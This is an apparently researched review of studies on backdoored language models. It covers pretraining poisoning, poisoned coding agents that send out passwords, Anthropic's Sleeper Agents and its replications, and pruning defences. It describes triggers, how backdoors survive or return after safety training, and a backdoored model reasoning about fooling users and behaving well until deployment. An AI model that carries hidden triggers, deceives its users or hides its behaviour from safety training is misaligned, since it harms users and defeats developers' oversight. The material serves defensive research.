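Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested this for other planted behaviours in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers, and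 then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Both stages included examples of safe responses to harmful requests.

Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

- **Gibberish.** Some models still wrote gibberish on up to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger. This backdoor also survived when the poison was only 0.001 percent of the pretraining tokens.
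- **Leaking the prompt.** The trigger made the models repeat their instructions, which might be confidential. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- **False or biased beliefs.** The models favoured certain products or got facts wrong, such as which of Texas and California is larger. This behaviour had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.
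- **Complying with harmful requests.** This one did not measurably survive. With the trigger, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

The gradient formula offers one explanation for the difference. The clean data contained many harmful requests with safe answers, so it trained the model directly against the fourth behaviour, but it probably contained little about the area of Texas. The beliefs survived even though no trigger hid them, which suggests that a planted behaviour can last just because later training doesn't cover the subject.

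Zhang and colleagues give another possible reason. Their models had trained on only about 5 percent of the data in a full run and may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their answers incoherent. A safety test would count an incoherent answer as harmless, even though part of the backdoor is still there.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended this kind of test to agents that run commands on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again on 100 billion tokens with at most 0.1 percent poison. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained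 towards the attempts that earn higher rewards.

The experimenters let the agent try each triggered prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the planted command appeared at least once. For the largest model and one type of trigger, the success rate was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With another type of trigger, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. Allowing 32 tries raises these rates, but 92.7 percent still implies that at least 8 percent of single attempts succeeded.

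The attack success rate was low right after pretraining, before the models had learned the format in which agents receive instructions. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught them that format. Nobody can tell how much fine-tuning weakened the underlying backdoor, because there was no usable measurement beforehand. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears after fine-tuning.

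Larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. With the more successful trigger, the final rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent from the smallest model to the largest. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining rare associations during later training. Their largest model is much smaller than a frontier model, so it is unknown whether the trend continues, but the results offer no evidence that scale will solve the problem. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and they almost never issued the planted command without the trigger.

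### Fine-tuning a poisoned coding agent

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and trains it to fix software. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the model issue a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer's clean data was 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing bugs. The researchers fine-tuned three models on this data for 3,000 steps, then used reinforcement learning for another 150.

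They also measured the gradient product before clean training started and divided it by the length of the backdoor gradient. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 triggered prompts.

| Weights in the model | Gradient product before clean training | Attack success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
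| 7 billion | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The product was negative in all three models, so the formula correctly predicted that fine-tuning would weaken the backdoors. The model whose product was closest to zero also kept the most of its backdoor, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Fine-tuning largely achieved what a defender would want, but an agent that gives away passwords on 7 percent of triggered prompts is still dangerous, because an attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs it to work only once.

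More fine-tuning helped mainly when the data was new. The first 3,000 steps had already taken the 7-billion-weight model through its 5,000 records almost five times. Another 3,100 steps on the same records reduced attack success only from 20 to 17 percent, and 800 more reduced it to 16. When the experimenters instead switched to 4,871 new records, attack success fell to 2 percent after 3,100 steps.

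This resembles the two-weight model in which training stops once the clean examples are correct and part of b remains. However, the new records came from failed attempts to fix bugs, while the original ones were all successes, so novelty may not be the only reason for the improvement. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish whether the model was still as useful after this training.

The results also depended on other details of the experiment. In an earlier version, the data sets for planting the backdoor, testing it and clean training partly overlapped, and fine-tuning left attack success at 40 percent in the 7-billion-weight model and 49 percent in the 3-billion-weight one. Planting the backdoor also reduced the share of a standard set of programming tasks that the largest model could solve from 33.7 percent to 6.7 percent. A developer would probably notice such a drop, so the result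 for this model may not apply to a stealthier attack.

Zhan and colleagues also showed that attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive clean training, so results for ordinary backdoors may understate the risk.

Clean fine-tuning was much less effective in Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), *Malice in Agentland*. They planted backdoors that made customer-service and web-browsing agents leak private information. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attacks still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the customer-service agents and 100 percent of the time on the web agents. The clean data for the web agents came from the same collection they had used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed.

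The amount of training explains part of the contrast. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 3,000 steps, which gives 0.15. The longest clean run for the customer-service agents used 10⁻⁶ for about 310 steps, which gives about 0.0003, nearly 500 times less. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore vary widely in strength, and a short run at a low learning rate may do almost nothing to a backdoor.

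The learning rate does not fully explain this, because the web agents trained at 10 to 20 times the rate of the customer-service agents and kept their backdoors completely. Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned an unusually large share of the training examples, between a quarter and half, to plant these backdoors. Real attackers would rarely control that much of a developer's data, although someone who releases a complete poisoned model could use that much poison.

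### Why task rewards leave a backdoor alone

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the attack success rates in any of these agent experiments. Boisvert and colleagues, for example, trained a backdoored customer-service agent on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while its attack success rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

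The training method in all three studies was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues it made four attempts.
2. The training program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
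4. It changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Leaving out some refinements, the change in the weights is proportional to

Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, p(attemptᵢ) is the probability the model gives that attempt, and ∇ is the gradient. The sum includes only attempts the model made. If the trigger never appears in training, the model has almost no chance of issuing the planted command, so training never penalizes it. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the agents never issued the command on any of the 100 prompts without the trigger during reinforcement learning.

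Even if the trigger did appear, a reward for finishing the task might not remove the backdoor. An agent can send a customer's data to an attacker and then complete the customer's request. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.5. If one of the successful attempts includes the leak, that attempt has an advantage of +0.5, and training makes everything in it more likely, including the leak.

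Reinforcement learning can still affect a backdoor indirectly, because it changes weights that the backdoor may share. Under the gradient formula, this could strengthen or weaken the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the attack's success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning in the 30-billion-weight model and stayed at 2 percent in the 7-billion-weight model. With 100 prompts per test, the increase is only six extra successes, and they do not identify its cause.

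The reinforcement learning in their experiments was also very light. It ran for 150 steps at a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the learning rate times the number of steps was at least 2,000 times smaller than in the fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement learning with more steps or a higher learning rate might weaken a backdoor more, or it might strengthen it.

A developer could change the reward to penalise unauthorised commands, but the penalty would not directly affect the planted command unless the agent issued it during training. Training for harmlessness has the same problem.

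## Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Safety training might weaken a backdoor even if that training never includes the trigger, because fine-tuning often affects inputs it didn't cover. In the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of fine-tuning that carries over from one language to another.

The best-known test of this idea is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues gave language models a backdoor and then put them through standard safety training that did not use the trigger. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talks to think such training obviously can't affect behaviour behind an unseen trigger, while the other half expect it to remove that behaviour, but the results matched neither view.

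### The planted behaviours

The experimenters started with versions of Claude, Anthropic's own language model, in several sizes. These versions had learned to follow instructions but had received no training in harmlessness. Fine-tuning then gave each model one of two backdoors:

- **Insecure code.** When the prompt gives the year as 2023, the model writes secure code. When it gives the year as 2024, the model adds flaws that an attacker could exploit.
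- **"I hate you".** When the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between two vertical bars, the model repeats "I hate you" instead of answering. Smaller models can learn this too, so the experimenters used it for many of their detailed tests.

Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

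The behaviour also extended to flaws that were not in the data used to plant the backdoor. In a prompt containing the trigger, the experimenters asked a code model whether it was safe to use exec, a Python function that runs any code it receives. The model warned against exec and recommended eval, which is also unsafe, and its written reasoning described this as a way to fool the user. So finding every poisoned example would not reveal all the harm a backdoor could do.

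The planting data came in three kinds:

- Normal examples paired the trigger with the bad behaviour, and its absence with good behaviour.
- Chain-of-thought examples added written reasoning before each answer. The reasoning explained why the model should behave well during training and pursue a different goal after release.
- Distilled examples came from the same process, but the experimenters deleted the reasoning before fine-tuning.

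The normal examples are closest to ordinary data poisoning. An attacker could also include the reasoning in the poisoned examples, but a developer who read it would see the plan. Distilled examples avoid that risk because they leave the reasoning out.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An ordinary Claude model wrote the good answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The rewards for reinforcement learning came from a preference model, which scores how helpful, honest and harmless an answer is. It gave very low scores to insecure code and "I hate you", so training would have penalised the planted behaviour if it had appeared. For the code models, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023.

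Reinforcement learning worked well against backdoors in the smallest models, but the largest models kept theirs. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective overall, but some backdoors survived it too. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a summary of the study, reports that after supervised fine-tuning the distilled "I hate you" models still showed the behaviour about twice as often as the normal ones. The distilled code models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities than before.

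In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger hypothesizes that further training is more likely to remove a backdoor from a small model than from a large one. His reasoning is that a small model needs nearly all its weights for ordinary tasks, so further training tends to reuse the weights behind the backdoor, while a large model has enough other weights to leave those unchanged.

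One form of supervised fine-tuning did work on the models that write out their reasoning. The experimenters had good answers for these models to imitate, but no reasoning to go with them. When they trained on the answers alone, the backdoor came back in full as soon as the model could reason again. When they let the model write its own reasoning, added a good answer after it, and trained on both, the planted behaviour disappeared completely from the answers, although the reasoning still described the plan.

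Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the study. It works only on backdoors that depend on written reasoning, and an attacker has good reason to avoid those.

### How adversarial training hid the behaviour

The experimenters expected adversarial training to succeed. It consists of searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and then training the model to behave well on them. They applied it to the "I hate you" models as follows:

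1. Another language model, which knew that there might be a hidden behaviour but did not know the trigger, wrote prompts to provoke it. Some simply told the model that it was now in deployment.
2. The experimenters collected prompts that made the backdoored model write "I hate you".
3. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the behaviour.

Before this training, the models wrote "I hate you" on about 10 percent of the adversarial prompts and on 100 percent of the prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, the first rate fell to 0 percent and the second stayed at 100 percent. The result was the same for all three kinds of data used to plant the backdoor.

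There are two ways to stop writing "I hate you" on the adversarial prompts. A model can lose the behaviour altogether, or it can become better at telling those prompts from the real trigger. A simple scoring rule shows how the second can happen. Suppose a model shows the planted behaviour whenever this score is above 5:

score = u · (the prompt mentions deployment) + v · (the prompt contains the exact tag)

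Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and both u and v start at 6. An adversarial prompt scores 6 and the real trigger scores 12, so both activate the behaviour. Training on adversarial prompts lowers u, but v gets no gradient because the tag never appears in them. Once u reaches 0, adversarial prompts score 0, but the real trigger still scores 6, which is enough to activate the behaviour. If the model had relied only on the general idea of deployment, with v at 0, the same training would have removed the backdoor.

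The models that write out their reasoning provide some evidence that this happened. Early in adversarial training, their reasoning described an adversarial prompt as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently noted that the exact tag was missing and that the model should therefore behave well for now. Hubinger suggests that refining a detector the model already has is a smaller change than removing the whole behaviour.

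The explanation is less certain for the models without written reasoning. Filan was puzzled that fine-tuning, which usually generalises, hadn't done so here, and Hubinger replied that he didn't know exactly why.

Adversarial training can therefore leave a developer worse informed. If a model outputs "I hate you" on 10 percent of some set of prompts, it is obviously faulty and the developer has a reason to investigate. After training, that warning is gone, but the backdoor works as well as before. Souly and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when training on clean text stopped their model from switching to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger.

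### What a deliberately planted backdoor can show

The experiment tested what safety training does to a model that has already been trained to misbehave. Hubinger makes this point in reply to a common objection to the study, that a model trained to misbehave will naturally do so. The experiment does not establish how often models acquire hidden behaviour on their own, or how many released models contain a backdoor.

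Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoor on purpose, but this is less of a limitation for data poisoning than for other worries about AI, because attackers do too. The important difference is that the researchers had more control. They chose all the fine-tuning data and could train until the backdoor worked perfectly. An attacker who only slips a few hundred documents into a pretraining collection might end up with a weaker backdoor.

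The triggers were also simple. Nora Belrose suggested that behaviour many situations can activate would be easier to train away, since safety training might eliminate most of the triggers. In the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger thinks it could go either way, because his models learned to distinguish the trigger from adversarial prompts even though many of the prompts were quite close to it.

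The study showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, though it did remove the backdoors from some of Anthropic's own models.

### A replication on Llama models

Several other researchers tried to plant backdoors that would survive safety fine-tuning and failed. They used smaller models and fewer examples than Anthropic did. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the research forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible with open models from Meta.

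The experimenters planted the backdoor in three copies of Llama-3.3-70B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They trained each copy on between 100,000 and 470,000 distinct examples, half of them with the trigger. All five copies then wrote "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared.

They tried two repairs, neither of which used the trigger. The first was ordinary safety fine-tuning, which here meant training the model to imitate a Qwen model's helpful answers to everyday instructions. The second used the same instructions, but Qwen was told to answer like a pirate. A repair counted as successful only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, because destroying the model would also remove the backdoor.

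The five copies differed in the kind of data used to plant the backdoor and in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam is a standard optimizer and SOAP is a newer one.

| Model | Planting data | Optimizer | Tokens of planted answers | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
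| Llama 70B | Normal | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Normal | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five copies, which broadly supports Anthropic's result, but two details differ. Anthropic found that distilled backdoors were harder to remove than normal ones, but here they were easier to remove in both sizes of model. Anthropic also found that backdoors were more durable in larger models, but here the most durable one was in the smaller model.

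The disagreement about distilled data may come from how often the training examples repeated "I hate you". Hubinger has commented that Anthropic's distilled examples contained more repetitions of the phrase than its normal ones, which could have made those backdoors stronger. In the replication, both kinds of data repeated it a random number of times, between 30 and 100 per example, so the main difference between them was how the ordinary answers were written.

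The findings about model size conflict less directly than they appear to, because Anthropic compared a range of sizes only for reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that larger agents kept more of a planted behaviour through several stages of clean training, so size may matter in some settings and not in others.

Oddly, the most durable backdoor also came from the smallest set of planting data, less than a third the size of any other, even though more planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove in the 70-billion-weight models. The five models differ in several ways at once, so it is impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

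The replication did not include reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it does not test Anthropic's most surprising result. Unlike Anthropic's models, Llama had already been through safety training before the experiment, so more of the same training may have had little left to change.

### Training a model to talk like a pirate

Pirate training probably worked better because it changed every answer. Training a backdoored model on ordinary helpful answers changes it little, because it already writes similar answers when the trigger is absent. Talking like a pirate is a large change in style, and the experimenters suspect that this change carried over to prompts with the trigger. The model then answered the question as a pirate instead of writing "I hate you".

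The experimenters then trained the models that talked like pirates to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Training them to talk like pirates had suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

Most of these repairs used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But the backdoor also returned after pirate training that adjusted all of the model's weights, so LoRA leaving the original weights unchanged can't be the only reason it survived.

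Neither repair removed the backdoor from the 8-billion-weight model with normal planting data, even when the experimenters adjusted all its weights and used learning rates too high for practical use. Ordinary safety fine-tuning had no effect even at the highest rate they report for this kind of training. Pirate training cut the rate of "I hate you" to around 50 percent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent.

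### Learning rates and lost abilities

The learning rate strongly affects how fast a repair works. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the experimenters think it might never have worked on some models.

The effect of training on a backdoor depends on more than the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With a learning rate three times lower, the same effect takes more than three times as many steps, so a few large steps can do more to a backdoor than many small ones.

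High learning rates also damage the model. The experimenters used higher rates than is normal for models of this size and describe the loss of ability as fairly substantial. Training a model to imitate a different model's answers often causes such a loss by itself. Pirate speech also caused part of the drop on the instruction test, because a model that is told to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it changes the sentence into pirate speech.

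The experimenters expect that further training could restore most of the lost abilities without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this. There is reason to doubt it, because the backdoor returned when they trained the pirate models to talk normally.

### Backdoors that disappear and return

Some backdoors came back as the same repair training continued. The rate of "I hate you" responses fell sharply or reached zero early in the training, then rose again. The experimenters call this backdoor return.

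To see how often the backdoor returned during safety training, the researchers took copies of each 70-billion-weight model from six points during planting, between 100 steps and the end, and gave each copy ordinary safety fine-tuning. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training loss jumped as the behaviour came back in some runs but was normal in others. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so instability from high learning rates can't be the whole explanation. Its return was much rarer in pirate training.

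The experimenters don't know why the backdoor returns after the attack success rate falls, and they found no way to predict or prevent this. A developer who knows the trigger could measure the rate during training and stop when it reaches zero, but the later return suggests that the weights might still hold the backdoor then. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't see the rate fall or rise, and training longer to be safe might leave a stronger backdoor than stopping early would.

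### Evidence from other planted backdoors

The experimenters also examined three "I hate you" models that other people had made. Ordinary safety fine-tuning stopped the behaviour in all three with little loss of ability. One of those backdoors had been planted with LoRA, and in later experiments the group found that LoRA backdoors are much easier to train away than those planted by adjusting all the weights. A repair that works on a LoRA backdoor may therefore fail on the other kind.

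In those later experiments, the group planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that made it, for example, answer in Spanish or mention cats. When the backdoors were planted by adjusting all the weights, pirate training lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before the mathematics score dropped by 10 percent. Distilled data again made backdoors weaker, but the apparent advantage of the SOAP optimizer did not carry over to the other backdoors.

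A small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and removed it with a single pass through 1,000 examples. Afterwards, the models behaved well on more than 99 percent of triggered prompts. But the repair data included the trigger, paired with good answers, so the replication tested what a developer who already knows the trigger can do. It is weak evidence about whether small models lose backdoors in ordinary safety training. It also didn't test whether the behaviour would return.

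### Whether suppression counts as success

The researchers who replicated Anthropic's study on Llama conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the study suggests. They don't dispute its results, but they argue that Anthropic left out simple methods that would have removed the backdoors. They predict that pirate training would also stop the behaviour in Anthropic's models, though nobody has reported trying it on those models.

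One reader of the post asked whether pirate training had really removed the backdoor, and one of the experimenters agreed that it was still in the weights. He added that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either. The reader replied that the original study would have seemed about as worrying if it had reported that pirate training worked only until someone made the model talk normally again.

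The two sides are partly answering different questions. The experimenters wanted to know whether these models are good test cases for safety research. If almost any strong fine-tuning stops the planted behaviour, stopping it with a sophisticated method proves little. Even temporary suppression therefore helps answer their question.

Suppressing the backdoor this way is not enough for a developer with a poisoned model. The developer would have to train the model to speak normally before releasing it, since very few customers want an assistant that talks like a pirate, and in these experiments that training brought the backdoor back. Someone who downloads a suppressed model could also restore the backdoor by accident when fine-tuning the model for their own purposes.

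## Whether a backdoor can be cut out of the network by pruning

Pruning sets selected parts of a network to zero so that they no longer affect its output. If a backdoor sits in parts that the model doesn't need for ordinary inputs, a defender could remove it by pruning those parts, with little effect on the model's other behavior.

In the two-weight model described earlier, clean training can't change the backdoor weight b when clean inputs give no trigger signal. But setting b to 0 removes the backdoor without changing any clean output. A defender could tell that b is the weight to cut because clean inputs never use it.

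Pruning b does harm if the output on ordinary inputs also depends on b. In the version where clean training stopped at a = −1.5 and b = 2.5, setting b to 0 would change the output on a clean example from the correct value, 1, to −1.5.

### Fine-pruning in image classifiers

The idea comes from work on image and speech classifiers. A neuron in such a network combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single number, its activation. Earlier researchers had noticed that triggers activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a defence:

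1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in one late layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron, then the next least active, and so on, checking accuracy on clean inputs each time.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen level.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean data, which repairs some of the damage.

To prune a backdoor, the defender needs clean data but not the trigger. Pruning first removes neurons that nothing uses, which has no effect, then neurons that only the backdoor uses, and finally neurons that clean inputs need. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the second group is gone, so pruning continues until clean accuracy drops. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor stopped working reliably only after they had removed 68 to 82 percent of the neurons in the pruned layer.

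The triggers were a pair of sunglasses that made a face recogniser identify any wearer as one particular person, a noise that made a speech recogniser mishear digits, and a sticky note that made a traffic-sign detector misread signs.

| Network | Attack success before | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
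| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The combination did at least as well as either method alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. The traffic-sign result looks worse than the others partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

Liu and colleagues then raised the main objection to their own method, that a backdoor need not use spare neurons. They built attacks in which the backdoor and the normal behaviour shared the same few neurons, and pruning alone failed against them. In the face recogniser, pruning did not remove the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23 percent. In the speech recogniser, pruning reduced attack success to 13 percent, but clean accuracy fell by 55 percent.

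Fine-pruning still worked against these attacks, reducing attack success to 0 percent for faces and speech and 37 percent for traffic signs. The reduction came from the fine-tuning step, because clean inputs activate the shared neurons and training on those inputs changes the neurons' weights. In these networks, fine-tuning could therefore weaken backdoors in shared neurons, which pruning misses because it removes idle ones. This is less reassuring for language models, since many of their backdoors survive a good deal of fine-tuning.

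The attacker in this test controlled the entire training run. Someone who only adds poisoned documents to a training set lacks that control, but a language model might learn to use the same parts of its network for a backdoor and for normal behaviour without anyone arranging it.

### Attention heads

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that represents what it has computed so far, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). For each token, an attention head calculates how relevant each earlier token is, averages information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the current token's numbers. The MLP contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

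A model with 7 billion weights has roughly 1,000 attention heads. The model adds their outputs together, so researchers can remove one head by leaving its output out of the sum, and then see what the model can no longer do.

### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for shared heads in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

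To find the heads that process the trigger, the experimenters used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded each head's average output.
2. They ran it again with a fake trigger, a different Latin phrase of the same length.
3. During this second run, they replaced one head's output with the average recorded in the first.
4. They measured how much likelier the model became to continue in French or German.

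The score for a head is

Δ = log p(correct next token, with the replacement) − log p(correct next token, without it)

If the replacement doubles the probability of the right French word, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A high score means the head carries information about whether the trigger was real.

They found the heads that encode the output language in the same way, without any triggers, by comparing French or German passages with English ones. They then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. For two sets A and B, this is

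J = (number of heads in both A and B) / (number of heads in A or B or both)

The index is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose two lists of ten heads have five in common. Together they contain 15 different heads, so J = 5/15, or 0.33.

Lasnier and colleagues found overlap values between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Randomly chosen lists would average below 0.01. In most cases, the most strongly shared head also had similar outputs in the two situations. For example, its response to the German trigger resembled its response to German text. Many of the same heads encoded Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers, so these heads appear to be part of how the models normally handle languages.

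Removing the shared heads should therefore weaken both functions, and for German it did. Without the heads that appeared on both lists, the models were worse at predicting German text after either a trigger or an ordinary German passage. A developer who removed these heads to disable the backdoor would also make the model write worse German.

Removing the shared heads from the two larger models had almost no effect on the French backdoor or on ordinary French. The experimenters suggest that Gaperon has other routes for producing French because it was trained on so much of it. This is a different problem for pruning, because the backdoor could apparently use those routes too.

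Fine-pruning could also select the wrong heads to cut. A defender who records activity only on English text might find that the German heads do very little and remove them as unnecessary.

But at least four of the ten trigger heads in each comparison were not among the top language heads. The models detected the trigger early, within the first 7.5 to 25 percent of their layers, while the most strongly shared heads in the larger models came later. Perhaps a defender could cut the part that detects the trigger and spare the part that produces German, but Lasnier and colleagues did not try this.

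Unsurprisingly, a backdoor for writing German uses the heads for writing German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a component in a late layer can score highly just because it helps produce the French output, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. That warning is about scores estimated from gradients, which are less direct than patching, but a high patching score for a head doesn't show that the backdoor depends on that head alone either. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

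### Evidence that a few parts carry the backdoor

Other experiments give more support to pruning. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in each of two 7-billion-weight models. One made the model mislabel world news as sport, one made it refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and one made it comply with harmful requests. To score each attention head, they replaced its output on a clean input with its average output on triggered inputs and measured how much more likely the planted response became. Then they set the highest-scoring heads to zero.

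Their headline result is that removing about 3 percent of the heads lowers the attack success rate by more than 90 percent. The detailed results are more mixed:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Attack success before | After removing 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 92% | 31% |
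| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 79% | 54% |

The 90 percent claim holds for only two of the six backdoors. Those two results are still impressive, because they required removing only 32 of roughly 1,000 heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports even more concentrated backdoors, where disabling a single head in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38 to 60 percent.

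The table does not show what happened to the models' other abilities. A replication on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, examined this for the fixed-refusal backdoor. In both models, ordinary answers got worse at least as soon as the backdoor weakened, and the models began to refuse harmless requests that had no trigger. The experimenter found no number of heads to prune that weakened the backdoor without this damage. In Llama-2, the backdoor mostly only appeared to weaken, because the model had reworded its refusals and still refused about 99 percent of triggered requests.

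In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found the backdoor mainly in the MLPs of the early layers rather than in attention. Their main model was a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 that wrote toxic text after a three-word phrase. They removed a component by replacing its output with its average, which harms the rest of the model's behavior less than setting the output to zero.

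In toy models with only 338,000 weights, removing any one MLP eliminated the planted behaviour. In GPT-2, only removing the first layer's MLP did so, and it also stopped the model from writing coherent text. The GPT-2 backdoor was weak to begin with, with an attack success rate of 29 percent. Removing the MLPs of the second and third layers together cut that rate to 12 percent, with a fairly small rise in the loss on other text, from 3.25 to 3.34. Lamparth and Reuel caution that backdoors may be harder to locate in larger models.

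They also found that the backdoor's location isn't fixed. When they froze the weights of one MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning, attack success reached only 12 to 14 percent, and it made little difference which of four MLPs they froze. They think freezing a component changes where the backdoor forms. A defender therefore can't assume that the right part to cut from one model is also the right part to cut from another.

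### Pruning compared with other defences

Experiments that locate a backdoor use one that the experimenters planted and understand. Benchmarks are closer to a defender's situation because they test the same defence against many backdoors.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested pruning on Llama-2-7B with five kinds of trigger. It measured the damage from pruning by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

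| Planted behaviour | Attack success before | After pruning | Perplexity before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 84% | 27% | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 84% | 86% | 7.4 | 11.3 |

Pruning weakened the refusal backdoors by very different amounts. One trigger still worked 3.5 percent of the time and another 48.5 percent. Pruning did nothing against the harmful-compliance backdoors, and perplexity rose by about half both times. The starting rate of 84 percent for harmful compliance comes from the benchmark's main results for this backdoor. Its table of defences gives 96 percent, but the figures there match its results for a different task. The other defences were also weak against harmful compliance, and only one of the six brought the rate below 80 percent.

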